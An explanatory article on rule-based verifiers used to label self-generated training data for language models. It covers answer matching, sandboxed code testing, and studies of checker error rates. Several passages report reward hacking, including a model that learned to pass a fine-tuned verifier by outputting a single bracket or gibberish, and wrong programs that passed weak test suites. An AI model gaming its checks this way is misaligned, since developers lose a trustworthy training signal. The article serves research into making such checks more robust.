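# Rule-based verifiers for self-generated training data, and their limits on open-ended tasks

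## How a model's own outputs become labelled training data

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of existing writing. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and produce working code. This second phase, called post-training, needs examples of good and bad behaviour. People used to supply most of them by writing good answers themselves or ranking the model's attempts. For tasks such as mathematics and programming, many of the examples now come from the model itself. It attempts a large set of prompts, a program labels each attempt as good or bad, and the labelled attempts become training data.

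Self-generated data is data sampled from the model that will learn from it, or from an earlier version of that model. A verifier is anything that automatically marks a model output as acceptable or not. A rule-based verifier is an ordinary program with fixed rules, which might compare two numbers, run some code or count words. Another trained model can also act as the verifier, and for some tasks, such as creative writing, developers have found little else to use.

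### The loop

GSM8K is a collection of grade-school word problems, with about 7,500 in its training set. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find how many she sold altogether. The dataset stores the answer, 72. A stored answer that a program compares with an output is called a reference answer.

The developers have the model solve the problem thirty times, with enough randomness in the sampling that the solutions differ. Each solution contains some reasoning and a final number, which a short program extracts and compares with the correct answer, 72. Perhaps twenty solutions pass, and the other ten end in 24, 96 or other wrong numbers. Training then makes solutions like those that passed more probable and, in most recent methods, makes solutions like those that failed less probable. The developers do the same for every problem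 in the set, then repeat the process with the updated model, which makes fewer mistakes, and different ones.

Nobody reads the solutions, so the accuracy of the labels depends on the program. The verifier can accept a bad output, which is a false positive, or reject a good one, which is a false negative. For example, it may reject a correct solution that ends in "seventy-two" because the program looks for digits. Rule-based checkers for mathematics produce far more false negatives than false positives, rejecting roughly one correct answer in ten according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. What counts as a bad output depends on what the designer chooses to reward. A solution can reach the correct answer of 72 through two arithmetic errors that cancel out. Gupta and Joshi count accepting it as a false positive only if the designer meant to reward valid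 reasoning.

### From keeping the good solutions to comparing good with bad

In *STaR*, an early version of the loop, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it attempt every problem in a dataset, writing out its reasoning. They kept only the solutions whose final answer matched the reference, trained the original model to reproduce them, and used the resulting model to generate the next batch. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a model thirty times its size trained to predict the answers directly.

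Zelikman and colleagues explicitly base the method on the assumption that reasoning that leads to the right answer is better than reasoning that doesn't. This is surely true on average, but CommonsenseQA offers five options per question, so a model that guesses blindly passes the check one time in five, whatever reasoning it wrote.

A model that trains only on its successes learns nothing from the problems it cannot solve, so training stalls. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, having it write a justification, and deleting the hint from the training example. They called this rationalization.

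*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also used the incorrect solutions that would otherwise be discarded. It labelled solutions by final answer for mathematics and by test cases for code, then matched correct solutions with incorrect ones for the same problem to form preference pairs, in which one output is labelled chosen and the other rejected. It used these pairs only to train a second model, which ranked the problem-solver's candidate solutions at test time. Together, the two models raised test accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points over earlier methods.

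Training on the pairs used direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, had designed for pairs ranked by human labellers. The mathematics is indifferent to who did the ranking, so a verifier's verdicts fit straight in. Training minimises this loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\text{average of}\;\log\big[\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w-h_l)\big)\big],\qquad h_w=\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{q(y_w\mid x)},\quad h_l=\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{q(y_l\mid x)}$$

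Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen output and $y_l$ the rejected one, and the average runs over all the pairs in the dataset. The model in training gives output $y$ the probability $p(y\mid x)$, and a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before this round, gives it $q(y\mid x)$. Each fraction measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one output. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the reference copy.

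At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen output by 10 and lowers that of the rejected output by 10. The sigmoid's input is then $0.1 \times (10 + 10) = 2$. Since $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, the loss falls to about 0.13.

Rafailov and colleagues show that this formula gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the model currently orders it, relative to the reference copy. That is sensible when the labels are right. But when the verifier has swapped the two outputs, the mislabelled pair influences a model that has begun to learn the correct ordering more than the correctly labelled ones do. The loss also depends only on the gap between the two outputs, so it can fall while both become less probable, as long as the rejected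 one drops faster.

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve maths problems using pairs of its own correct and incorrect solutions. They started from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, and sampled 30 solutions to each problem in GSM8K. They marked each solution by comparing its final answer with the reference answer, then drew 10 pairs per problem, which gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs a round. With the plain DPO loss, the correct solutions became less probable during training, and accuracy after one round was 61.8%. Adding a term that directly rewards the model for giving the correct solution a high probability raised accuracy to 73.1%. Training on the correct solutions alone, as in the first round of STaR, gave 65.2%. Pang and colleagues suggest that this did less well than DPO with the added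 term because training on only correct solutions also makes incorrect ones more probable, since the two look so much alike.

Accuracy started at 55.6% and rose over four rounds to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. Shrinking gains are expected when the set of prompts is fixed. For the last two rounds, Pang and colleagues made the sampling more random, hoping to still get enough wrong solutions to pair with the right ones.

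### Using the verdict directly as a reward

Besides being used to form pairs, verdicts can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those with higher rewards. The rewards had usually come from a reward model, a separate model trained on preferences to score outputs. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of models, replaced the reward model with a verifier and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An output received 10 points if the verifier accepted it and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty if the model drifted too far from its starting version.

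The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with reference answers and half instructions with constraints that a program could check. The eight-billion-parameter model made modest gains. Its accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder competition problems of the MATH dataset, and its score on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, rose from 81.1% to 82.4%. The model had already been through DPO before this training, which left less to gain.

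The method became famous with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its training used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which scores each output against the others for the same prompt. If the model produces $G$ outputs with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, output $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the $G$ rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less so. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs per question. If 4 of the 16 are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right output gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Rare successes count for more. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats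 as a critical weakness of the method. It is the same stall that Zelikman and colleagues met with STaR.

The reward in *DeepSeek-R1* was the sum of two rule-based parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The first model, R1-Zero, was trained this way without first being fine-tuned on human-written examples. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. According to Gupta and Joshi, this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is now the basis for most open reasoning models.

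### Why developers wanted rules

The most obvious reason to label outputs with rules is that it saves time and labour. A computer can compare two numbers almost instantly, while a loop that produces tens of thousands of outputs per round would generate more than a team of annotators could keep up with. Using a reward model instead is also laborious. To train one for helpfulness, DeepSeek curated 66,000 pairs of responses and had an earlier model judge each pair four times, with the order of the two responses shuffled. It then had to train the reward model, and would have to train any successor too. Rules still require some human work. People wrote the solutions in GSM8K before any program could compare anything with them, but the rule saves them from having to judge each new output.

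The other reason was that trained reward models can be exploited in many ways through reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well without being good. *DeepSeek-R1* cites this risk as the reason for not using such models in its reasoning training. The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes rule-based validation as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation" and recommends it wherever possible. *Tulu 3* provides some experimental support. Adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's rewards made the results noisier and did worse on GSM8K than using the verifier's rewards alone.

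A fixed rule may still be unsafe. It cannot drift or start rewarding a confident tone, but it can have a gap, and a model that samples millions of outputs has a good chance of producing one that wrongly passes. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

### SkillWeave: one system, six kinds of check

Most work so far covers one or two domains, where the choice of check is fairly obvious. In *Skill Weaving*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to cover nearly everything people use a language model for. Their system, SkillWeave, trains a separate copy of one general model for each domain on self-generated data, then compresses the differences between the copies and the original into small add-on modules. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the base model, with 64 candidate outputs per prompt. An appendix describes how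 the system marks these outputs.

| Domain | Check | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Pattern matching extracts the final number and compares it with the reference answer | Exact match | Any mismatch |
| Code | The program runs in a sealed environment against test cases | Passes every test and gives the same output as the reference solution | Fails a test, raises an error or never finishes |
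| Reasoning | Answer correctness, plus simple filters for length and form | Right answer; preference for structured, varied and specific text | Wrong answer; very short or long-winded text |
| Dialogue with explicit constraints | Rules for keyword counts, length, repetition, banned words, format, paragraphs and tone | Satisfies the rules | Breaks a rule |
| Open dialogue | Two reward models score quality, helpfulness and harmlessness | Average score between the 10th and 90th percentiles | Scores outside that range, at either end |
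| Agent tasks, such as database queries | The official criteria of each benchmark | For a query, the result matches the stored result | Any other result |

The checks grow weaker towards the middle of the table. A short program can verify that a number equals 72, but it can only guess from surface signs whether a piece of reasoning is "logically structured". Tone is out of place in a list whose other items can all be counted.

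Rules cannot judge the quality of open dialogue. If someone asks for help naming a bakery, there is no reference answer and nothing to run, and a word limit would not separate a good name from a dull one. Shi and colleagues therefore score such outputs with two published reward models and average the results. Their appendix lists this under rule-based verification, but the only rule is the percentile cut, which they introduce to keep the data balanced and to avoid preference bias. SkillWeave generates the outputs itself, but its standard for good conversation comes from the two outside models, which fits poorly with its description as a system that improves on its own data alone.

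A variant of DPO then trains the model on the marked outputs. The main text of *Skill Weaving* gives the standard DPO loss, but the settings in the appendix describe a loss that divides each output's log-probability by its length and drops the reference copy $q$. The stated reason is that a reference copy adds little when the model wrote every output in the pairs.

### What happens when the model marks its own work

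Alternatively, the model can judge its own outputs. In self-rewarding, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model scores its responses against written criteria and then trains on the resulting pairs. Shi and colleagues replaced their own self-improvement stage with this method and left the full fine-tuning and the compression unchanged.

| Benchmark | Base model | SkillWeave | With self-rewarding instead |
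|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 84.5 | 91.0 | 89.2 |
| MATH (mathematics) | 51.9 | 62.5 | 54.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 69.5 | 75.0 | 70.3 |
| MBPP (code) | 75.4 | 77.8 | 76.3 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 65.8 | 76.2 | 72.4 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 82.4 | 88.6 | 84.3 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 75.9 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open instructions) | 28.3 | 52.8 | 50.8 |

SkillWeave's own stage scores highest in every row of the comparison. On MATH it leads self-rewarding by 8.1 points. Self-rewarding achieves only about a quarter of SkillWeave's improvement over the base model on MATH, and less than a sixth on HumanEval. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap largely to unreliable self-judgement. This is plausible for mathematics and code, because a model that cannot solve a problem is poorly equipped to notice that its solution is wrong.

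But the experiment does not isolate that cause. It replaced the whole self-improvement stage, not just the labels, and the original self-rewarding method differs in other ways too, such as generating new prompts each round. A cleaner test would keep the prompts, sampled outputs and loss the same and change only the labels. The results in the two reasoning rows are also open to doubt, because ARC and BBH are listed among the training sources.

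Only the dialogue rows bear on open-ended tasks, and they provide little evidence about rules. No rule labelled the open dialogue in either case, so the rows compare two outside reward models with the model's own judgement. In AlpacaEval 2, a version of GPT-4 compares the model's responses to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own. The difference of 2.0 points is small for a test of this size, where the standard error of a single score near 50% is about 1.8 points. The score is also the raw win rate, without the benchmark's correction for longer answers.

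On IFEval, SkillWeave beats self-rewarding by only 0.3 points, even though a program can check every instruction in the benchmark and SkillWeave trained on constraints of the same type. This fits poorly with the expectation that rules help wherever they apply. Perhaps a model can already tell well enough whether it has used a keyword three times, or perhaps mixing constrained and open prompts in the dialogue training blurred the effect. The published numbers are not enough to separate these explanations.

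Shi and colleagues write in their limitations section that rule-based verification works for structured tasks such as code and mathematics but becomes difficult in creative writing or abstract conversation, "where no clear correctness criteria exist."

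## Answer matching: when two answers count as the same

Checking an answer against 72 is easy because there are few ways to write 72, but fractions are harder. Suppose a problem asks for the probability of drawing a red ball from a bag, and the dataset stores 1/2 as the reference answer. One solution ends in "1/2", another in "0.5" and a third in "one half". All three are right, but a program that compares them with the reference character by character accepts only the first.

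### Extract, normalise, compare

The program first has to find the answer, which may come after several pages of reasoning. Developers usually tell the model to write it after a fixed phrase such as "Final Answer:", or to put it in a box using a command from LaTeX, the standard notation for typesetting mathematics. The program then extracts the marked text. If the model doesn't mark its answer, the program may find nothing or pick up the wrong number. Extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH dataset by up to 10 points, according to Gupta and Joshi.

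The next step, normalisation, removes differences that don't affect meaning, such as spaces, a final full stop or the words "the answer is". It may also convert variants of a LaTeX command to a single form. The three solutions are now reduced to "1/2", "0.5" and "one half".

The program then tests whether the answer is equivalent to the reference. If the reference is "1/2", a string comparison accepts only "1/2". Converting both to decimals also accepts "0.5", usually with some tolerance, so that 0.33333 can pass for 1/3. For answers that contain variables, algebra software can subtract one expression from the other and test whether the difference simplifies to zero, as it does for x(x + 2) and x² + 2x. "One half" still fails unless someone has written a rule for number words.

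In *Omni-R1*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a checker of this kind that they built to train a model that reasons with images. It compares answers numerically, then algebraically, then cautiously as text, with a few special rules for multiple-choice letters and chemical formulas. They put the most reliable comparison first because their priority was to avoid accepting wrong answers.

None of these comparisons uses the question, although it can determine whether an answer is correct. If the task is to simplify an expression, a model that copies the expression unchanged still gives an answer algebraically equal to the reference. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) lists this among more than 30 recurring patterns of error in answer checking. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. Answering 1 + 3.14 is wrong in an exact calculation but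 acceptable in an applied problem that expects a rounded value. A rule that compares only the two answers gives the same result in both cases.

### An audit of four checkers

Testing a checker normally requires someone to decide by hand which of its verdicts are wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this by rewriting the reference answer in ways that cannot change its meaning, such as turning 1/3 into 12/36 or adding a space. If a checker rejects one of these rewrites, it has made an error. Other rewrites deliberately change the meaning to test for false positives.

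The September 2026 audit applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers. Two of the checkers were Math-Verify, a widely used library from Hugging Face, under different settings. The table shows the results for rewrites that preserve meaning. The last column is calculated from Xin's published counts.

| Checker | Accepted, among forms it claims to handle | Accepted, among all 31,266 rewrites |
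|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Cascade of string, numeric and symbolic tests | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | about 42% |

Xin's headline range, 53.8% to 95.2%, comes from the middle column. Xin describes the inputs as identical, but each checker's percentage leaves out answer forms outside its documented scope. The string normaliser's percentage therefore omits sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejects. On the full set it does no better than the cascade. The last column is probably more useful to a developer, since a model that writes 12/36 loses its reward whether or not the documentation lists that form as unsupported.

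The cascade accepted every rewrite it could parse, but on the other 12.7% it crashed or returned no verdict. Math-Verify always returned a verdict, but it was often wrong. In its default setting, 93.0% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation. For example, it accepted the LaTeX for 1/2 but rejected it when followed by a full stop. In earlier guidance, Hugging Face had attributed such failures to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin's result suggests that some are easier to fix, since stripping a full stop takes one line of code.

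Still, these percentages are a poor guide to how often checkers fail in use. Half of the rewrites only changed whitespace or punctuation, and a model that boxes its answer will usually put the full stop outside the box. Xin also notes that the variants are not equally common in real outputs.

The audit's most striking false positive came from the cascade, which accepts a number $a$ for the reference $b$ if

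$$|a-b|\le 0.0001\times|b|$$

The permitted error grows with the reference. When the reference is 9,999, the program allows an error of 0.9999, so it rejects 10,000. When the reference is 10,000, it allows an error of exactly 1, so it accepts 10,001. For a reference of one million, any whole number within 100 would pass. In Xin's test, the cascade rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. The average, 16.0%, does not show this threshold.

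A tolerance makes sense for measurements and rounded decimals, but large whole numbers often come from counting problems, where being off by one is a common mistake. Requiring exact equality whenever the reference is a whole number would catch these errors, though it would also reject a rounded result such as 9,999.9999. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers.

### How many correct answers real checkers reject

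*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on answers written by models. The researchers drew 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, collected 8,000 answers from models of different strengths, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each answer as matching the reference or not. In a separate test on 1,000 examples, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

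They then ran three rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong reasoning model. They measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts. Precision was at least 0.99 on all four mathematics datasets. Recall varied much more:

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
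| Verl (mostly string matching) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The last column comes from an additional dataset of questions in fields such as physics and finance. On these questions, Math-Verify rejected more correct answers than it accepted. In mathematics, the correct answers it rejected typically included an angle of 45° when the reference answer was π/4, and a formula written out in full when the reference used binomial coefficient notation.

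Verl, the weakest of the three checkers, rejects 14% of correct answers on average, while the other two reject 7% to 8%. Huang and colleagues give the 14% in their introduction as the average for checkers generally. More worryingly, recall fell as the models giving the answers became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems that only strong models can solve, whose answers tend to take more complicated forms. If they are right, a checker that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for a stronger one, even on the same dataset.

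*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger count. Xu and colleagues sampled four solutions to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and graded them with Prime Verifier, another common rule-based checker. It rejected 226,000 solutions that contained a boxed answer. Two language models then regraded these, and a solution counted as correct only if both accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected solutions, or 38.5%, were correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models on one.

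The abstract of *TinyV* mistakenly gives this figure as a share of all responses, but the 87,000 are less than a tenth of everything the model produced. Even when a checker is fairly good, many of the answers it rejects can be correct. For example, if 90 of 100 answers are correct and the checker accepts 93% of those, it wrongly rejects about 6. If it also rejects all 10 wrong answers, nearly 40% of its rejections are mistakes. This share rises as the model improves, even if the checker gets no worse. This matters for any method that uses the rejected answers as examples of what not to do.

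Xu and colleagues also sorted the errors by cause. The most common was natural language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval versus an inequality. This ranking fits poorly with Xin's conclusion that the problem is mainly untidy strings. Xin chose which rewrites to test and could include only those equivalent by construction, which leaves out most of what people write in words. A better normaliser would remove the errors that Xin found, but it would not let a program interpret "one half", let alone "all real numbers except 3".

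### Repairs and what they gain

A natural fix is to keep the rule and have a small language model recheck only the answers it rejects, since rules seldom accept a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to do this and used it with Prime Verifier to train two seven-billion-parameter models. This added 6% to the training time. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 54.5% with TinyV against 51.8% without it for one model, and 60.0% against 57.2% for the other.

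Most of that gain comes from one benchmark of 250 problems, which Xu and colleagues put together because the answers are hard to check. The first model scored 68.7% on this benchmark with TinyV and 58.6% without. TinyV raised the first model's average on the other three benchmarks by only 0.2 points, and the second model's by 1.6. The training problems were also chosen from those Prime Verifier had made mistakes on, so TinyV had many errors to correct.

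Huang and colleagues used the same arrangement, which they call a hybrid verifier, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had not been trained for checking. The model they trained with this verifier averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% with the rule alone, but training took 25.7% longer. In general science, where the rule missed over half of the correct answers, a hybrid verifier raised accuracy on the GPQA-Diamond test from 41.4% to 45.0%. That test has only 198 questions, so the difference is about seven.

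Replacing the rule with a trained model can help even less. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, which classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved the model being trained by only 0.8 points when it supplied the rewards. Model-based verifiers can also accept nonsense, which rules mostly avoid. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their small verifier to make it more accurate, the model being trained learned to pass the check by outputting a single bracket or gibberish.

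*AutoVerifier*, from August 2026, instead extends the rules themselves. Each rule can return "correct", "incorrect" or no verdict, and a language model judges only the answers on which no rule gives a verdict. To write the rules, Zhao and colleagues ran the system on 5,000 labelled examples and grouped its recurring mistakes. A stronger model then proposed a rule for each group. They kept a proposed rule only if it made no new errors on all 5,000 examples.

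One such rule accepts "6.79" for a reference of "6.79 Nm", but only if the question specifies newton metres as the unit. If the answer contains several final numbers or an unfamiliar unit, the rule returns no verdict. Whether two answers are equivalent depends on the question, and this rule partly accounts for that.

On four collections of answers with known labels, AutoVerifier was right 93.05% of the time, against 91.29% for the same language model without the rules. The rules also reduced calls to the model by 32.13%. Math-Verify scored 65.80% and exact string comparison 57.38%, though at least one of the collections deliberately leaves out easy cases. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 of the remaining disagreements by hand and found that 53 involved doubtful labels or ambiguous questions, which no checker could have settled. They did not train a model with AutoVerifier's verdicts, and the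 experience with xVerify suggests that a better classifier may not produce a much better model.

### What a match leaves open

Even a perfect matching program only checks whether an answer agrees with the reference, which may be wrong. If GSM8K stored 71 as the answer to the problem about Natalia's clips, every correct solution would fail, and only solutions with a mistake that happened to lead to 71 would pass. The precision figures from Huang and colleagues don't measure errors in the references, because GPT-4o judged the answers against those same references.

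Faulty references are not rare. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming test, and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database questions. They also describe an attempt to build a deliberately mislabelled dataset from a model's wrong answers. Of these "wrong" answers, 16.4% were correct, because some references were incomplete and some equivalence tests had failed. In that study, only rechecking the labels fixed the problem.

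Liu and colleagues met the same problem when they built VerifierBench, a test set for verifiers, from over 1.3 million model responses. Their annotators kept finding questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong standard answer, and responses that broke off halfway. To avoid penalizing a model for a bad question, they gave these cases a third label, "invalid", which most training loops lack.

A correct answer may also rest on faulty reasoning, and how often this happens depends largely on how easy it is to guess the answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 20 of 100 attempts and guesses blindly in the other 80. On five-option questions like those in CommonsenseQA, 16 of the 36 solutions that pass, or 44%, will contain worthless reasoning. On the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the 80 guesses would produce a correct answer less than once in ten rounds of 100 attempts.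 The true rate is surely higher, because real mistakes cluster on plausible numbers, but a large range of possible answers still gives a good deal of protection.

Checking each step would be the direct solution, but it is much harder than matching answers. Liu and colleagues write that models which verify individual steps are unstable and expensive, and have not clearly outperformed outcome checks in reinforcement learning. Such models may also reward how an argument looks rather than whether it is correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to score well with a step checker, but lost 43% of its gain in reward once its solutions were rephrased. Human labels are also imperfect, since about 20% of those in PRM800K, a collection of judgements on single steps of mathematics solutions, are wrong.

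Finally, a question may have more than one correct answer. If a problem asks for a prime number between 10 and 20 and the dataset stores only 13, a matching program rejects 11, 17 and 19. Liu and colleagues recommend listing every correct answer in the dataset so that the program can accept any one of them. This works only when the list is short enough to write down. A question such as "give a polynomial with roots 2 and 3" has infinitely many correct answers, so the program has to check that the polynomial equals zero at 2 and 3 rather than compare it with a reference answer.

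### How far matching reaches

The high precision and decent recall of matching rules come mostly from datasets that suit them. Xu and colleagues point out that developers often leave out problems whose answers are hard to check, so models are never trained on them. A model they trained on 5,000 problems with simple answers scored 53.0% on their benchmark of hard-to-check problems. The same model scored 58.6% when trained on harder-to-check problems, even with the unaided Prime Verifier. Test sets for checkers have similar gaps. VerifierBench excludes proofs, open-ended problems and numerical answers for which the acceptable margin is unclear.

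*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu et al., 2025) examined two collections of exam questions that had not been selected for easy checking: 773,000 Chinese school mathematics problems and 638,000 college-level questions from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics. Only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the multi-subject questions had a single-number answer that a rule could check. These figures somewhat understate what rules can do, because a checker with symbolic algebra could handle some of the remaining answers. But the reference answers in the mathematics collection often mix the result with an explanation or answer several sub-questions at once. They average between 34 and 54 words, depending on the school level, compared with one word in GSM8K and 1.3 in MATH.

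Su and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions from each collection, rewarding it when the reference answer appeared word for word in its output. In mathematics, even this simple rule raised accuracy from 43.4% to 57.2%. Rewards from a large language model that compared each output with the reference raised it to 62.7%. On the multi-subject questions, the rule raised accuracy from 15.0% to 24.2%, barely above the 23.1% achieved by training the model to reproduce the reference answers directly.

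They also tried a softer rule, which gave partial credit for the share of words that appeared in both the output and the reference. This left the model at 41.7% in mathematics, below its starting score. The failure is unsurprising, since answers with opposite meanings can share most of their words, as "the pressure increases" and "the pressure decreases" do.

An expert has written down the right answer to each of these questions, and the only difficulty is recognising it when it is worded differently. Language models seem to be fairly good at that. Two models, each given the reference, agreed closely on which outputs were correct, although they could share the same mistakes. In the 2026 version of *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues call the reach of rule-based verifiers "surprisingly narrow even in structured domains". They also found that rule-based rewards can produce worse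 results as free-form training data from many subjects increases.

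## Running code against tests: when passing counts as correct

Two correct programs for sorting a list of numbers may not share a single line, so a developer would learn almost nothing by comparing a new program with a stored one. Developers instead run the program on inputs whose correct outputs they know and check what it returns.

### Inside the sandbox

Code that a language model writes may delete files, use up all the memory or never stop. Developers therefore run it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. The sandbox is often a container, which has its own temporary files and usually no network access.

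The checker extracts the code from the model's output, which often contains explanations too. It puts the code in a file with the tests, starts a fresh sandbox, sets limits on running time and memory, and runs the file. Each test calls the function with a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. The checker records the outcome and deletes the sandbox, so nothing one program leaves behind can affect the next.

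A program fails if it crashes or exceeds its memory limit before returning an answer. Endless loops are harder to handle because no general method can distinguish them from slow programs that would eventually finish. The checker therefore stops any program still running at the time limit and counts it as a failure, so it also rejects correct programs that are too slow.

The checker usually accepts a program only if it passes every test, so a program with one small mistake gets the same label as one that gets nothing right. Some training pipelines instead reward the share of tests passed, but then a "sorting" function that returns its input unchanged earns credit for every test whose list is already in order.

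The checker is also software and can have bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives the example of a checker that treats printed text as evidence that a program works. Other bugs make correct code fail. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), 23 of 50 patches known to be correct failed in a custom-built test environment. Among other faults, the environment could use only one testing tool, and some projects needed another. Running the known-correct patches beforehand exposed these faults, and this check takes little effort for anyone who has known solutions.

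### A faulty function that passes

Suppose the model answers the sorting request with this Python function:

```python
def sort_numbers(items):
    return sorted(set(items))
```

The suite has three tests, which are the first three rows below.

| Input | Expected output | Actual output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | Pass |
| [5, -1] | [-1, 5] | [-1, 5] | Pass |
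| [] | [] | [] | Pass |
| [2, 1, 2] (not in the suite) | [1, 2, 2] | [1, 2] | Would fail |

If a function converts its input list of numbers to a set, it removes repeated numbers and so loses data whenever the list contains duplicates. If none of its three tests includes duplicates, the program can pass all three and enter the training data as a good example.

A specification says what a program should do for every permitted input. A test suite only samples those inputs, so passing it is evidence that a program is correct, and the strength of that evidence depends on the sample. If a bug affects a fraction $p$ of all inputs and someone draws $n$ test inputs at random, the chance that every test misses the bug is

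$$(1-p)^n$$

If a bug affects 5% of inputs, three tests miss it 86% of the time, and 105 tests miss it about 0.5% of the time. If a bug affects one input in 10,000, even 105 tests miss it 99% of the time.

People who write tests choose inputs deliberately. An experienced programmer would probably try a list with duplicates, and one well-chosen test can be as useful as thousands of random ones. But a script that never repeats a number within a list will never expose a bug that appears only with duplicates, however many lists it generates.

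### What stronger tests reveal

HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short programming problems, originally had only a few tests for each problem. In 2023 the EvalPlus project expanded the test suites about 80-fold. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on the measure. The added tests found errors in many programs that had passed the original ones.

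Training also rewards wrong programs that pass the tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how much this matters, using MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises with about three tests each. EvalPlus provides about 105 extra tests per exercise. Zhang used GRPO to train two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the exercises, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing only the extra tests. Zhang kept everything else the same and repeated each run with five random seeds.

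The version trained with the original, "leaky" tests received 8.37 points more reward in training. On 292 tasks that neither version had trained on, it scored 0.20 points lower than the other version under the extra tests. The additional reward came from an easier check and did not reflect a measurable difference in skill.

Zhang preregistered the main comparison and set 1.5 points as the margin below which the harm would count as small. The upper confidence bound on the gap was 0.75 points, well within the margin. But the margin is generous, because training improved performance on the new tasks by only about two points in either version. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The experiment rules out severe harm in a small model over 400 training steps, but it is weak evidence about longer training of a larger one.

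Part of the explanation is that the untrained model already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs that the leaky tests rewarded, and they did not become more common during training. When a GRPO group contains both correct programs and wrong ones that pass, all of them receive the same reward, so the reward does not favour the wrong ones. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, however, every passing program failed the extra tests, so only wrong programs received a positive advantage.

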